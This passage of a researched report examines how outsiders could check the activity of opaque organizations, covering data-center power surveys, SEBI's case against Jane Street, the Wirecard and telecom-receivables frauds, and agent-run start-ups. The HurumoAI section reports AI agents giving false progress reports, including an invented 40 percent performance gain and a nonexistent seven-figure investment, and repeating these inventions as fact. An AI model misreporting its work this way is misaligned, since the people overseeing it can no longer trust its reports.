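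At Abilene, an outsider could also easily assign new construction to the wrong company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand there to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900-megawatt site. An analyst using satellite images who credited each new building to OpenAI would have overstated its computing capacity at Abilene by about three-quarters.

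The type of work a data center does is just as hard to see. Chips can train a new model, answer paying customers' requests or run the owner's experiments, and all three turn electricity into heat. Guidi and colleagues could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing at their 403 sites. The type of work matters when checking an AI developer's revenue, because a developer that spent a year training models it never sold could use as much power as one with millions of paying users.

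Capacity can still set an upper limit on some claims. A company that says it answers a billion requests a day needs enough chips to do so. An investigator could work out whether it has them, but only with a complete list of its sites, because the company might rent more chips in a building that nobody has linked to it.

### Who could require companies to report their power use

Utilities know how much electricity each large customer buys, but they rarely publish those figures. Federal statistics have not provided them either. According to Grist, surveys of utilities' sales tend to divide customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, with no category for data centers.

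The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, can legally require companies to answer its surveys. In 2024 it used emergency authority to begin surveying cryptocurrency miners, whose sites, like data centers, are buildings full of computers. Two mining companies sued, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive, and the EIA halted it, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

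In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) announced three pilot studies of data centers, in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in these places and planned to ask each about at least one site, including its electricity consumption, energy sources, servers and cooling, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*. Participation was voluntary, so companies could decline to disclose their consumption.

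On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of capacity. It expects about 1,400 respondents and will take public comments until 26 January 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The first survey would take place in 2027. The proposal covers separate buildings, data centers that occupy a defined part of a larger building, and campuses that share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

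Other rules would cover only larger users. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more in a register of large loads for PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and a dozen other states. It also says that on 1 December Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would have the EIA add computing sites to the form on which utilities already report their sales. As of early December 2026, though, no federal database let anyone outside the companies and their utilities look up the measured consumption of a particular US data center.

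The proposed survey would replace assumed load factors with reported consumption, removing the largest uncertainty in the Harvard-led estimate. Its usefulness to an investigator would depend on what the EIA publishes. Statistical agencies commonly release totals by state or region to protect the companies that respond, and a total for Texas would not show whether the machines in Abilene were busy.

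Even a figure for each site would cover the whole building. If the EIA surveys operators, as it did in the pilots, Crusoe would answer for Abilene, and Crusoe is two companies removed from OpenAI. A smaller user would be even harder to identify. At the power levels assumed for Abilene, a 1 MW data center could run about 340 chips. A firm that rented 340 chips in a 100 MW building would account for about 1 percent of the building's electricity, and its name would not have to appear on any form.

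## Jane Street in India: an automated trading firm with no retail customers

Some businesses that run on computers leave a far more detailed record than an electricity bill, but only an exchange and its regulator can read it. Jane Street, a New York firm founded in 2000, trades securities with its own money. On the morning of 17 January 2024, its companies entered about 113,000 successful orders to buy shares in 11 Indian banks in a little over two hours. Only automated systems can keep up that pace of roughly 15 orders a second.

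The total comes from a July 2025 order in which the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index. The National Stock Exchange (NSE), where the trades took place, sent the order to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Jane Street denies the accusation, and the case is still open.

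Consumer-facing data could not have revealed these trades. Jane Street has no shops and sells nothing to the public, and an exchange matches buyers with sellers without telling them who is on the other side. About 1.6 million people and firms traded options on the same index that day. Many of them may have traded with Jane Street, but their bank records would show at most a transfer to a stockbroker.

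### What outsiders knew before 2024

Jane Street is private, but some of the figures it gave lenders reached the press. According to those figures, its net trading revenue for 2023, roughly what it earned from trading before paying staff and most other costs, was about $10.6 billion. That total covers the whole group and does not show which countries or strategies the money came from.

Regulators' registers showed more of the firm's structure. Jane Street has licensed companies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and a US register of brokers lists some of its affiliates. The audited accounts of JSI Investments, a Mumbai company, listed Jane Street Group as its ultimate owner.

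A subsidiary's accounts can show large profits yet omit most of what its group earns in a country. Bloomberg reported that the Indian arm's trading gains rose nearly sixfold to 47 billion rupees, or about $550 million, in the year to March 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). But SEBI's figures show that JSI Investments earned only 11 percent of the group's Indian trading profits between January 2023 and March 2025. A Singapore company earned 70 percent and a Hong Kong company 19 percent.

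A list of the group's assets would have been misleading too. In the first five months of 2025, its foreign companies held an average of $1.8 billion in Indian government bonds at month-end, and only $37 million in shares. The bonds were collateral for very large derivatives positions that often lasted less than a day, so the companies were not the cautious bond investors they appeared to be.

### How a lawsuit revealed the Indian trades

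In early 2024 two traders, Doug Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left Jane Street for the hedge fund Millennium. Jane Street sued them and Millennium on 12 April, claiming that the traders had taken an "immensely valuable" strategy. It blacked out most of the complaint's description of the strategy. A week later, at a hearing in Manhattan, it emerged by accident that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion in 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

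Jane Street had tried hard to keep the country's name secret. Its lawyer told the judge that even naming it would lead others to begin "picking apart" the details, but the defendants' lawyers accidentally revealed it, BNN Bloomberg reported. The judge refused to bar Millennium from using the strategy. In May he ordered Jane Street to identify the trade secret it was suing over, according to BNN Bloomberg.

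Millennium replied that the traders were using techniques found in any textbook. The defendants also pointed out that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two men left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). Those results weakened Jane Street's claim of large losses, and the public learned from their disclosure that the Indian business was still growing.

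The companies settled in December 2024 without disclosing the terms (Claims Journal, 2024). The strategy never became public in court, and much of the evidence was still blacked out that month (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Outsiders had learned only the country, the type of contract and one year's profit.

SEBI began examining Jane Street's trades in April 2024 because of press reports about the lawsuit. In July it asked the National Stock Exchange to investigate, and in August Jane Street explained its trades in writing. The exchange delivered its report in November. In December SEBI set up a new team after noticing that a few traders were taking by far the largest risks on days when index options expired. On SEBI's instructions, the exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025 to stop certain trading patterns. SEBI alleges that the firm traded in a similar way again in May, and it issued its interim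 order on 3 July.

### What SEBI alleged

The case mostly concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. An option on the index pays out according to the index's level when the option expires. SEBI converted the options into an equivalent amount of shares and found that trading in Bank Nifty options on 17 January 2024 was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 banks' shares. Someone who moved the price of the shares could therefore affect a much larger market.

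SEBI described two trading patterns. On 15 days, Jane Street allegedly bought bank shares and futures heavily early in the session, which held up the index, while building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index back down. On six other days, it allegedly traded heavily near the close to move the index's final level in favor of its options. Three of those six days were in May 2025 and involved the broader Nifty index.

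The main sums in the order are below, converted at about 85 rupees to the dollar:

| | Rupees | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **17 January 2024** | | |
| Net purchases of bank shares and futures in the morning | 43.7 billion | $514 million |
| Growth in the options position betting on a fall | 321 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Profit on Bank Nifty options that day | 7.3 billion | $86 million |
| **January 2023 to March 2025** | | |
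| Profit on index options | 433 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Profit on all trading in India | 365 billion | $4.3 billion |
| **All 21 days in the order** | | |
| Alleged unlawful gains | 48.4 billion | $570 million |

SEBI alleges that Jane Street made $570 million unlawfully between January 2023 and March 2025, about an eighth of the firm's $4.3 billion in Indian profits for that period (Fortune, 2025). SEBI has not accused the firm of earning the rest unlawfully, although it said that the other trading days still needed investigation.

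SEBI was concerned about small investors, many of whom trade index options without trading the underlying shares. It found that 91 percent of individuals who traded futures and options in the year to March 2025 lost money, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi's reply on withheld documents*. That figure covers the whole market, so it doesn't measure how much anyone lost to Jane Street.

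### Jane Street's defence

In a memo to employees that the press reported in July 2025, Jane Street described the trades as basic index arbitrage. An arbitrageur compares the price of an index's shares with the price implied by its options and, when their prices differ, buys the cheaper one and sells the other. Such a trader could also buy bank shares while betting against the index, and lose money on one side while making more on the other, so this combination of trades does not by itself prove manipulation.

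SEBI's best reply is that the options position Jane Street added on the morning of 17 January was 7.3 times its purchases of shares and futures, so those purchases offset only about a seventh of it. The rest was a bet that the index would fall. SEBI also argued that buying and selling on such a scale within a day made little economic sense on its own, since Jane Street lost about $23 million on the shares and futures over the 15 days. It inferred from the repeated pattern that the most likely purpose was to move the index. The published parts of the case include no message or code in which anyone at Jane Street states that purpose.

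One of SEBI's measures is good evidence that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but it does not show how far the firm moved the price. To show pressure on prices, SEBI compared each trade's price with that of the trade before it and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank's shares that morning, Jane Street's trades added up to a rise of 1,653 rupees and everyone else's to a fall of 1,659 rupees, although the share cost about 1,000 rupees and fell by 6. Totals like these build up whenever one trader keeps paying the sellers' asking price while others accept the buyers' lower bids, because the price moves back and forth between the two and every purchase counts as a small rise.

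Jane Street also points to two earlier reviews, a November 2024 report by the exchange and a December 2024 report by SEBI's own surveillance department. Both reportedly found no evidence that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reported that, according to the firm, the first review covered 16 of the 27 months in SEBI's main examination period and the second covered 17. Neither could have considered the trades of May 2025. Jane Street's lawyer said the new investigation followed a complaint by a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates.

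### Where the case stands in late 2026

SEBI barred the four Jane Street companies from trading until they deposited the alleged gains. They paid on 14 July 2025 while reserving the right to challenge the order (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that the ban had ended, but the exchanges agreed to keep watching the firm's positions until the investigation is over (NSE). Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India by September 2025 (Republic World, *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents*, 2025).

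That month Jane Street went to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI's decisions, to demand more documents. The tribunal told SEBI to explain why it was withholding them and effectively paused SEBI's hearings. After several postponements, including one reported in Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026), the two sides argued the matter in autumn 2026. Jane Street again denied manipulation on 5 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The next day SEBI called the amount of data Jane Street wanted "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026).

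Jane Street wants, among other things, logs that identify the traders on the other side of its deals. SEBI's lawyers answered that the traders' names are irrelevant because nobody has accused Jane Street of colluding with them, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. On 21 October, in the latest reported step, the tribunal received written arguments and postponed its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. The decision will settle only which documents Jane Street gets. SEBI is still investigating whether the firm manipulated the index.

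### Why the regulator could see what data vendors could not

An exchange has to know whose money is at stake in every trade, so its records link each order to an account and, in India, each account to a tax number. SEBI could therefore ask the exchange for a second-by-second record of everything four Jane Street companies had done. It ranked the group's days by profit on Bank Nifty options, took the 30 most profitable, selected the 19 on which options expired, and examined the trading on those days minute by minute. This analysis, with one day added from an earlier review, produced the 18 days at the core of the case.

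Public price data shows when trades happened, at what price and in what quantity, but not who made them. On 17 January, Bank Nifty opened sharply lower, which the press attributed to disappointing results at HDFC Bank, and then rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes of trading. On a price chart, the rise could easily have passed for ordinary bargain hunting. SEBI had the account records and could see that Jane Street spent about $67 million on the shares and futures of the six largest banks in those minutes while adding an options position of about $1 billion against the index. Over the whole morning, the firm made 23 percent of all purchases of Kotak Mahindra Bank's shares, while the next largest buyer made 8 percent.

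The exchange publishes some figures by type of investor. Foreign investors made up 8 percent of India's equity options market in the eleven months to February 2024, according to BQ Prime's *Jane Street's Trade Boosts Foreign Interest in Lucrative Indian Options Market*. That total would have included Jane Street's companies in Singapore and Hong Kong alongside many other firms, so a data vendor could not have worked out any one firm's share.

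Records of a single account would not have been enough either. Indian rules stop foreign investors from buying and selling shares on the same day, so JSI Investments, the Indian company, made those trades while the foreign companies held large derivatives positions. Its share trading alone made it look like a trader that kept losing money. SEBI connected the four companies through their ownership filings and the janestreet.com domain on their account applications.

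Even with this access, SEBI did not open its examination until a lawsuit abroad drew its attention to the firm, eight months after the first of the 21 days. The two reviews that reportedly cleared Jane Street used the same kind of records. Exchange data can establish who traded, when and how much, but it can leave the reasons for the trades open to dispute.

### Radio towers and licences

Trading firms that compete on speed leave other traces that anyone can look up. Microwaves travel through air faster than light travels through glass fiber, so some firms send prices and orders between distant exchanges along chains of radio towers. In the United States, each link needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission, whose database lists the licence holder and the antennas' locations.

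*A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) used these filings to reconstruct the networks that connect Chicago's futures exchange with the stock exchanges' data centers in New Jersey. One of the fastest belonged to New Line Networks, a joint venture between two trading firms, Jump Trading and KCG. An analyst who plots the towers can also calculate a network's speed. A signal needs at least about 4 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,190 kilometers between the two ends, and each detour between towers adds to that.

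Licences and towers are good evidence that a firm has invested in a fast link between two places, but they don't show which orders it sends, whether it makes money or whether it trades honestly. As with data centers, the licence holder may also rent capacity to others. Licences and towers would have revealed little in the Indian case, because the alleged scheme depended on large positions held for hours, and a firm with computers inside an exchange's data center doesn't need a tower to trade there.

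### How far an AI-run organization would resemble Jane Street

Consumer-facing data reveals little about Jane Street for the same reasons it would reveal little about an AI-run organization. The firm's daily business consists largely of messages between computers, its profits can appear in several countries, and observers can't tell what it is doing from its premises or spending. The exchange would hold the same records even if AI systems made all of a trading firm's decisions, because an order belongs to an account whether a person or a program sent it.

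Jane Street's trades in India passed through a few supervised venues. The exchange could warn the firm, and SEBI could freeze its accounts through banks and custodians. An AI-run organization that sold software services, or earned its income from payments between AI agents, might instead spread its sales over many private platforms. No single exchange would have a record of them all, and there might be no regulator entitled to ask for one.

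Jane Street also has human owners, licences it could lose and more than 2,600 employees. SEBI could question people at the firm about its trades and hold them to the assurances they gave in reply. SEBI's examination began with press reports about two traders whom Jane Street sued after they changed jobs. A firm with no staff could not have come to SEBI's attention in this way.

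## Invented business customers: Wirecard and the telecom receivables loans

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported years of revenue from business that appears never to have existed. Lenders accuse the telecom entrepreneur Bankim Brahmbhatt of borrowing hundreds of millions of dollars against money that his supposed customers did not owe, which he disputes. In both cases the claimed business partners were other companies, so the conditions that shopper data requires were missing.

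### Wirecard's partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. The money it processed came from shoppers, but a card panel could not have measured its revenue because card statements show the shop's name, not the payment processor's.

Much of the reported business ran through three partners: Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. Wirecard said that it found merchants and that the partners processed their payments. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned after critical press reports, explains the bookkeeping. For example, if a merchant paid a €45 fee on €1,000 of card payments and the partner kept €15 of the fee, Wirecard would record €45 of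 revenue and €15 of costs, and the partner would owe it €30.

According to Wirecard's books, most of this money then went into escrow accounts that an outside trustee managed, as security for Wirecard's promise to cover the partners' losses on reversed payments. Invented profits usually leave a company short of cash because no customer has paid. The escrow accounts let Wirecard explain why the cash was held elsewhere. KPMG noticed that the balances grew roughly in step with partner revenue.

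The Financial Times obtained an internal spreadsheet showing that the partners supplied €541 million of revenue in 2016, just over half of the group's total. They also supplied €290 million, or 95 percent, of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Al Alam alone accounted for €173 million of those earnings on €4.2 billion of payments, about 4.1 cents for every euro processed. On the same figures, the rest of Wirecard earned about 0.2 cents per euro. An 18-fold difference needed a good explanation, even though risky merchants pay higher fees.

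### From a leaked spreadsheet to the banks' denial

Whistleblowers had passed the spreadsheet and other internal documents to the newspaper, which began publishing its findings in January 2019. One whistleblower said that the revenue of Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary, which booked much of the partner business, never passed through the subsidiary's bank accounts. The documents also named customers. Reporters contacted 34 merchants whose payments Al Alam had supposedly handled, and found that some apparently no longer existed.

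The reporters also visited addresses in the Philippines. One supposed partner's address was the home of a retired seaman, and PayEasy shared its premises with a bus company. These visits raised serious doubts but could not settle whether the businesses were real, because a real payments firm may need little more than computers and a few staff.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, initially acted against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned investors for two months from taking new short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and Financial Times reporters over suspected market manipulation. Short sellers can profit from spreading false rumors, but they are also among the few outsiders who earn money by finding fraud, and the ban removed that reward while the allegations were unresolved. Söller points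 out in *Wirecard-Prozess* that neither BaFin nor EY, the auditor that approved Wirecard's accounts year after year, noticed the false figures.

After a special audit from October 2019 to April 2020, KPMG concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018. The partners had not handed over transaction data for those years, and nearly all the documents KPMG received were electronic copies whose authenticity it could not check. Wirecard had said that no formal minutes existed of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but EY gave KPMG minutes of those meetings on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of the report.

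The evidence for the partners' payments was even weaker. KPMG could trace €85 million of them using statements from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary. For about €1 billion more, it had only confirmations from the trustee, who had ended the relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered its inquiries. Bank statements supported only about 8 percent of the payments in Wirecard's books.

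Some of KPMG's results were favorable to Wirecard. For about 40 percent of the partner revenue, KPMG could match the partners' statements almost completely to the contracts. Wirecard also supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG's first analysis, which it stressed was unfinished, found no material difference between these records and the accounts, and no significant reason to doubt that the data was authentic. But Wirecard had supplied both the records and the accounts, so their agreement could not show that any merchant had made a sale.

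In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), Wirecard told investors that the audit had found no "incriminating evidence" of false accounting. Five days later, Wirecard (2020) claimed in a second statement that the partner revenue had been proved to the standard of an annual audit, citing the contracts, the partners' accounts, and balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. An investor who read only these statements could easily have missed that KPMG had been unable to establish whether the revenue existed.

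KPMG had also seen letters, dated 16 and 17 March 2020, in which two banks appeared to confirm that they held money for Wirecard. It wanted direct replies from the departments at each bank that normally handle such inquiries, but the pandemic delayed the replies. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were forged. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

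### The trial of Wirecard's former managers

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich with two other managers since December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inflating the accounts with invented revenue to deceive lenders, and put the damage at €3 billion. The court plans to announce its verdict on 14 January 2027, but further delays are possible, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, a December 2026 report from the news agency dpa. The report puts the missing money at €1.7 billion, less than the €1.9 billion that Wirecard announced in 2020 and Söller still uses.

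In September 2026, Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the Wirecard trial, said that extensive investigations had found no sign that the partner business existed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Wirecard's insolvency administrator reached the same conclusion about the Asian business. In November, cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reported that he had also found no trace of the missing money.

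Braun says the business was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. He blames a group around Jan Marsalek, the former sales chief, who fled in 2020. Födisch said there was no evidence for that theory either. Co-defendant Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's operations in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. He was central to building a network of sham companies through which Wirecard booked the revenue. The third defendant, the former chief accountant, denies taking part. The court has yet to rule on each defendant's guilt, but according to dpa, the accounts were false beyond doubt.

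### Lending against unpaid invoices

Brahmbhatt's companies routed large volumes of phone calls over the internet for other telecom operators, a service that consumers never see. He also founded Carriox, which said it bought receivables (money that customers owe on invoices) from his telecom companies and others.

This business is called factoring. Suppose an operator owes a supplier $100, payable in 60 days. The factor might pay the supplier $97 immediately and collect the $100 later. To buy more invoices, it might borrow $85 from a lender and pledge the invoice as collateral. If the factor fails to repay, the lender can collect from the operator, but only if the operator really owed the $100.

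HPS Investment Partners, a private lending firm, began financing Brahmbhatt's companies in 2020. Its investment grew to about $440 million, with help from the French bank BNP Paribas, according to Mint's *How fake invoices duped BlackRock Unit into a $400 million loan*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. The invoices named some of the world's largest telecom companies as customers, and those companies could probably have paid if the invoices had been genuine.

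Public records contained warnings before HPS made the loan. Three telecom companies had sued Brahmbhatt or his companies for allegedly using services and refusing to pay, and one claimed that a Brahmbhatt company had overstated its revenue. The lawsuits were settled or went to arbitration. Pennsylvania had also suspended another Brahmbhatt company's utility status in 2017. These records gave a lender good reason to ask the customers directly about the invoices, though they did not prove that any were false.

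### How the email checks worked

HPS hired the accounting firm CBIZ to audit the collateral every year. In summer 2025, HPS asked for the first time to see the messages that CBIZ had used to validate the invoices. CBIZ told a Carriox executive to email the telecom companies, ask them to confirm what they owed, and copy in the auditors.

An analyst at HPS noticed that the domain in one email address did not match the supposed customer's website. HPS then found the same problem in other messages. Replies in the name of the Belgian operator BICS came from belgacomics.com, not the company's real domain, bics.com. The false address was plausible because BICS was once called Belgacom International Carrier Services.

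Anyone who registers an internet domain can create email addresses under it, so a borrower that supplies a false address can both receive the auditor's question and answer it. Copying in the auditor makes no difference, because the auditor sees real emails exchanged with an impostor.

HPS's lawyers contacted the real companies. On 18 July a member of BICS's security staff replied that the messages were "a confirmed fraud attempt" and that BICS had nothing to do with them. HPS's lawyers also said they had found apparently forged customer signatures on contracts.

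By November 2026, investigators had identified 26 allegedly fabricated confirmations in the names of 18 telecom companies, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets*. The confirmations covered receivables of about $158 million. Someone could have checked the whole amount by calling all 18 companies on the phone numbers listed on their websites.

### Where the Brahmbhatt cases stand

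The lenders sued in New York in August 2025, and Brahmbhatt and his companies filed for bankruptcy on 12 August. The dispute became widely known in October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the lenders had accused him of fabricating receivables to secure more than $500 million, as Business Today's *BlackRock-backed lender alleges $500 million fraud by Indian-origin telecom entrepreneur* (2025) recounts. The Wire's *Gujarat origin tycoon named in USD 500 million fraud* quotes the lenders' lawyers describing "assets that existed only on paper". Brahmbhatt disputes the allegations through his lawyer.

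HPS wrote its loan down to zero, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Fraud Fears Loom After BlackRock’s HPS Zeros Out Bad Loan* (2025). By November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into at least two of the companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025). The FBI also opened an investigation.

Seven of Brahmbhatt's bankrupt companies, including Broadband Telecom, are now trying to recover about $243 million that they say he diverted through entities he controlled. An officer appointed by the US bankruptcy court traced about $190 million to a company in Mauritius. Singapore's High Court granted an asset freeze on 23 October 2026, and the Gujarat High Court in India froze assets belonging to Brahmbhatt and his associates on 2 November. The Indian judge found a prima facie case, which is enough to protect assets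 during a lawsuit but is not a finding of fraud.

### Who controlled the answers

In both cases, the people checking the claims received many confirmations, but most came from the company under suspicion or through someone it had chosen.

| Evidence | How it reached the person checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance confirmations from Wirecard's partners | From companies that Wirecard had presented as its partners | Supported Wirecard |
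| Escrow confirmations | From the trustee, without bank statements | Supported Wirecard |
| 200 million payment records | From Wirecard | No material difference from the accounts in KPMG's interim analysis |
| Reply from the Philippine banks | From the banks themselves | Denied that Wirecard was a customer |
| Emails confirming telecom invoices | From addresses that allegedly belonged to impostors | Supported Brahmbhatt's companies |
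| Reply from BICS | To HPS's lawyers, who contacted BICS directly | Denied sending the emails |

In each case, the decisive answer came from the real counterparty, through a channel the company did not control. Leaked documents, visits to addresses and a suspicious domain name still mattered because people learned from them whom to ask. Without them, HPS might have kept accepting the emails, and the Financial Times would not have known which merchants to contact.

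In a more recent dispute, counterparties of the commodity trader Radiant World similarly told at least five banks that some of the invoices behind its financing were not genuine, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Jefferies fund wins Singapore asset freeze against Radiant World*. Radiant World denies wrongdoing.

### Whether auditors already do this

Auditors routinely ask a company's counterparties for confirmation. The international standard on external confirmations, ISA 505, tells auditors to choose whom to ask, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly. EY's demand for better evidence in 2020 also helped bring Wirecard down. An outside investigator may therefore gain little by repeating the work of an auditor who followed the standard closely.

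But the checks in these two cases often fell short of that. For the Wirecard escrow accounts in 2016 to 2018, KPMG received the trustee's word but no confirmation from the bank. It found no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the trustee's reliability before appointing it. In the telecom case, the borrower's own executive sent the emails. HPS paid for annual checks of its collateral for years before it asked to see the emails those checks relied on.

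In May 2020, Wirecard defended its partner revenue by arguing that it came from individual merchants, not from the partners. If so, a partner's confirmation could not establish that the merchants existed. Similarly, KPMG rejected the evidence as insufficient for a forensic investigation because the documents covered Wirecard's dealings with each partner but not the whole chain of transactions. An ordinary audit doesn't usually trace the whole chain either.

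Contacting a partner directly would not have solved this problem. KPMG spoke to representatives of two partners in March 2020, and their accounts of the partnership largely matched what KPMG had already heard elsewhere. A company that takes part in a deception can reply from its real office and email address, so the person checking needs to ask a counterparty with no reason to lie, such as a bank or a merchant further along the chain.

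For a business with few customers, independently confirming invoices is much easier than using a spending panel. If a fraction f of a company's invoices is false and an investigator checks n at random, the chance of missing every false invoice is (1 − f)^n. If half the invoices are false, five checks would miss them all only about 3 percent of the time. If a tenth are false, the investigator would need 29 checks to bring that chance below 5 percent. Both figures assume that every customer contacted replies honestly, and a company with some real customers could steer the investigator towards them.

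Impersonation may also become harder to spot. *Former Telekom Malaysia US Executives Charged In Alleged RM80 Million Fraud Scheme* reports that in 2026 US prosecutors accused three former Telekom Malaysia employees of impersonating companies and people to deceive auditors, suppliers and others. The three allegedly used an AI-assisted impersonation tool to trick human resources staff into paying employees who did not exist. A familiar voice on a call would be poor evidence of the speaker's identity if the person under investigation had supplied the phone number.

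Outsiders also have no general right to an answer. HPS's lawyers represented a large lender, and BICS had reason to reply because someone was using its name. A customer asked by a journalist about an ordinary invoice may cite confidentiality or ignore the question, and neither response would show whether the sale was real.

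## Businesses run by AI agents, and payments between agents

By late 2026 several people had handed the daily work of a business to AI agents and published the results. The businesses were small, and nearly everything known about them came from their founders, some of whom were selling the technology. These businesses are still the closest examples of an AI-run organization.

### HurumoAI, a start-up with agents as staff

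The journalist Evan Ratliff created HurumoAI in July 2025 to test predictions that one person could soon run a billion-dollar company, as he explained in Wired's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*. He had two AI co-founders, Kyle and Megan, and three AI employees. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how the commercial platform Lindy.AI gave each agent a persona, an email address, a phone number and an account on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

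Within three months the agents had built a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for people who feel like procrastinating and emails them a summary. Ratliff said in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that by spring 2026 the app had some users but no revenue, and Kyle's pitches to investors had raised no money.

The agents' progress reports were unreliable. The agent acting as chief technology officer once reported that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40 percent, when no development work had taken place. Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimated that about 10 percent of what the agents told him was invented. According to Rock-Torcivia, the agents also kept each invention in memory and later repeated it as fact.

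This is a problem for anyone checking such a company from its own records. An auditor reading HurumoAI's messages might have found several agents referring to the same investment, but they could all have been relying on one false entry. Wirecard's records also agreed with one another, though prosecutors say people arranged that deliberately, whereas at HurumoAI nobody had to intend a deception. A bank statement would have settled the question in both cases.

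Ratliff did much more work than one would expect at an AI-run company. He had to check which results were real, and the agents generally stopped working unless he prompted them. They could also be hard to stop. After he joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of API credit before he shut them down. The agents also assigned tasks to a human intern, whom Megan supervised, and then forgot they had done so.

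Outsiders could have seen a website, a podcast and, for a while, the agents' LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn prohibits automated users and soon banned all the agents except Kyle, who gained more than 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Ratliff and Kyle to give a video talk to over 500 employees, and LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. Until the bans began, a staff count based on online profiles would have been too high by five.

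### Polsia, one founder with thousands of customers

Polsia has reported far more revenue than HurumoAI, but most of the evidence comes from its founder, Ben Broca (Ben Cera in some interviews). He launched the company in December 2025 to sell agents that build and operate small online businesses. A customer supplies an idea, and the agents write the software, run advertisements, answer support requests and email a report each night. Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* gives the price as $50 a month plus 20 percent of the business's revenue.

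In March 2026, Broca put Polsia's run rate at $4.5 million, and Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, said she was generally skeptical of start-ups' revenue claims. Broca later claimed $10 million. He has no employees but uses an outside law firm and a company that supplies infrastructure for agents. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had 10,000 paying customers and had raised $30 million from investors, according to *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, a reprint in the Hindustan Times.

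These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the customers' businesses earned. If 10,000 customers each paid $50 a month, subscriptions would bring in $500,000 a month. A run rate of $10 million is about $833,000 a month, which leaves $333,000 from other sources. Even if all of that were Polsia's 20 percent share, the customers' businesses would together have taken in about $1.7 million a month, or $167 each. The real average was probably lower, because Broca said in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate* that the run rate also included one-off sales such as domain names.

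Broca also said that about half of new customers cancelled in their first month, and that many of them had signed up only to look around. A run rate is calculated as if these people would pay for a year. If 4,000 of the 10,000 customers had joined in the latest month, about 2,000 would soon leave, and Polsia would have to replace a fifth of its customers to stay the same size.

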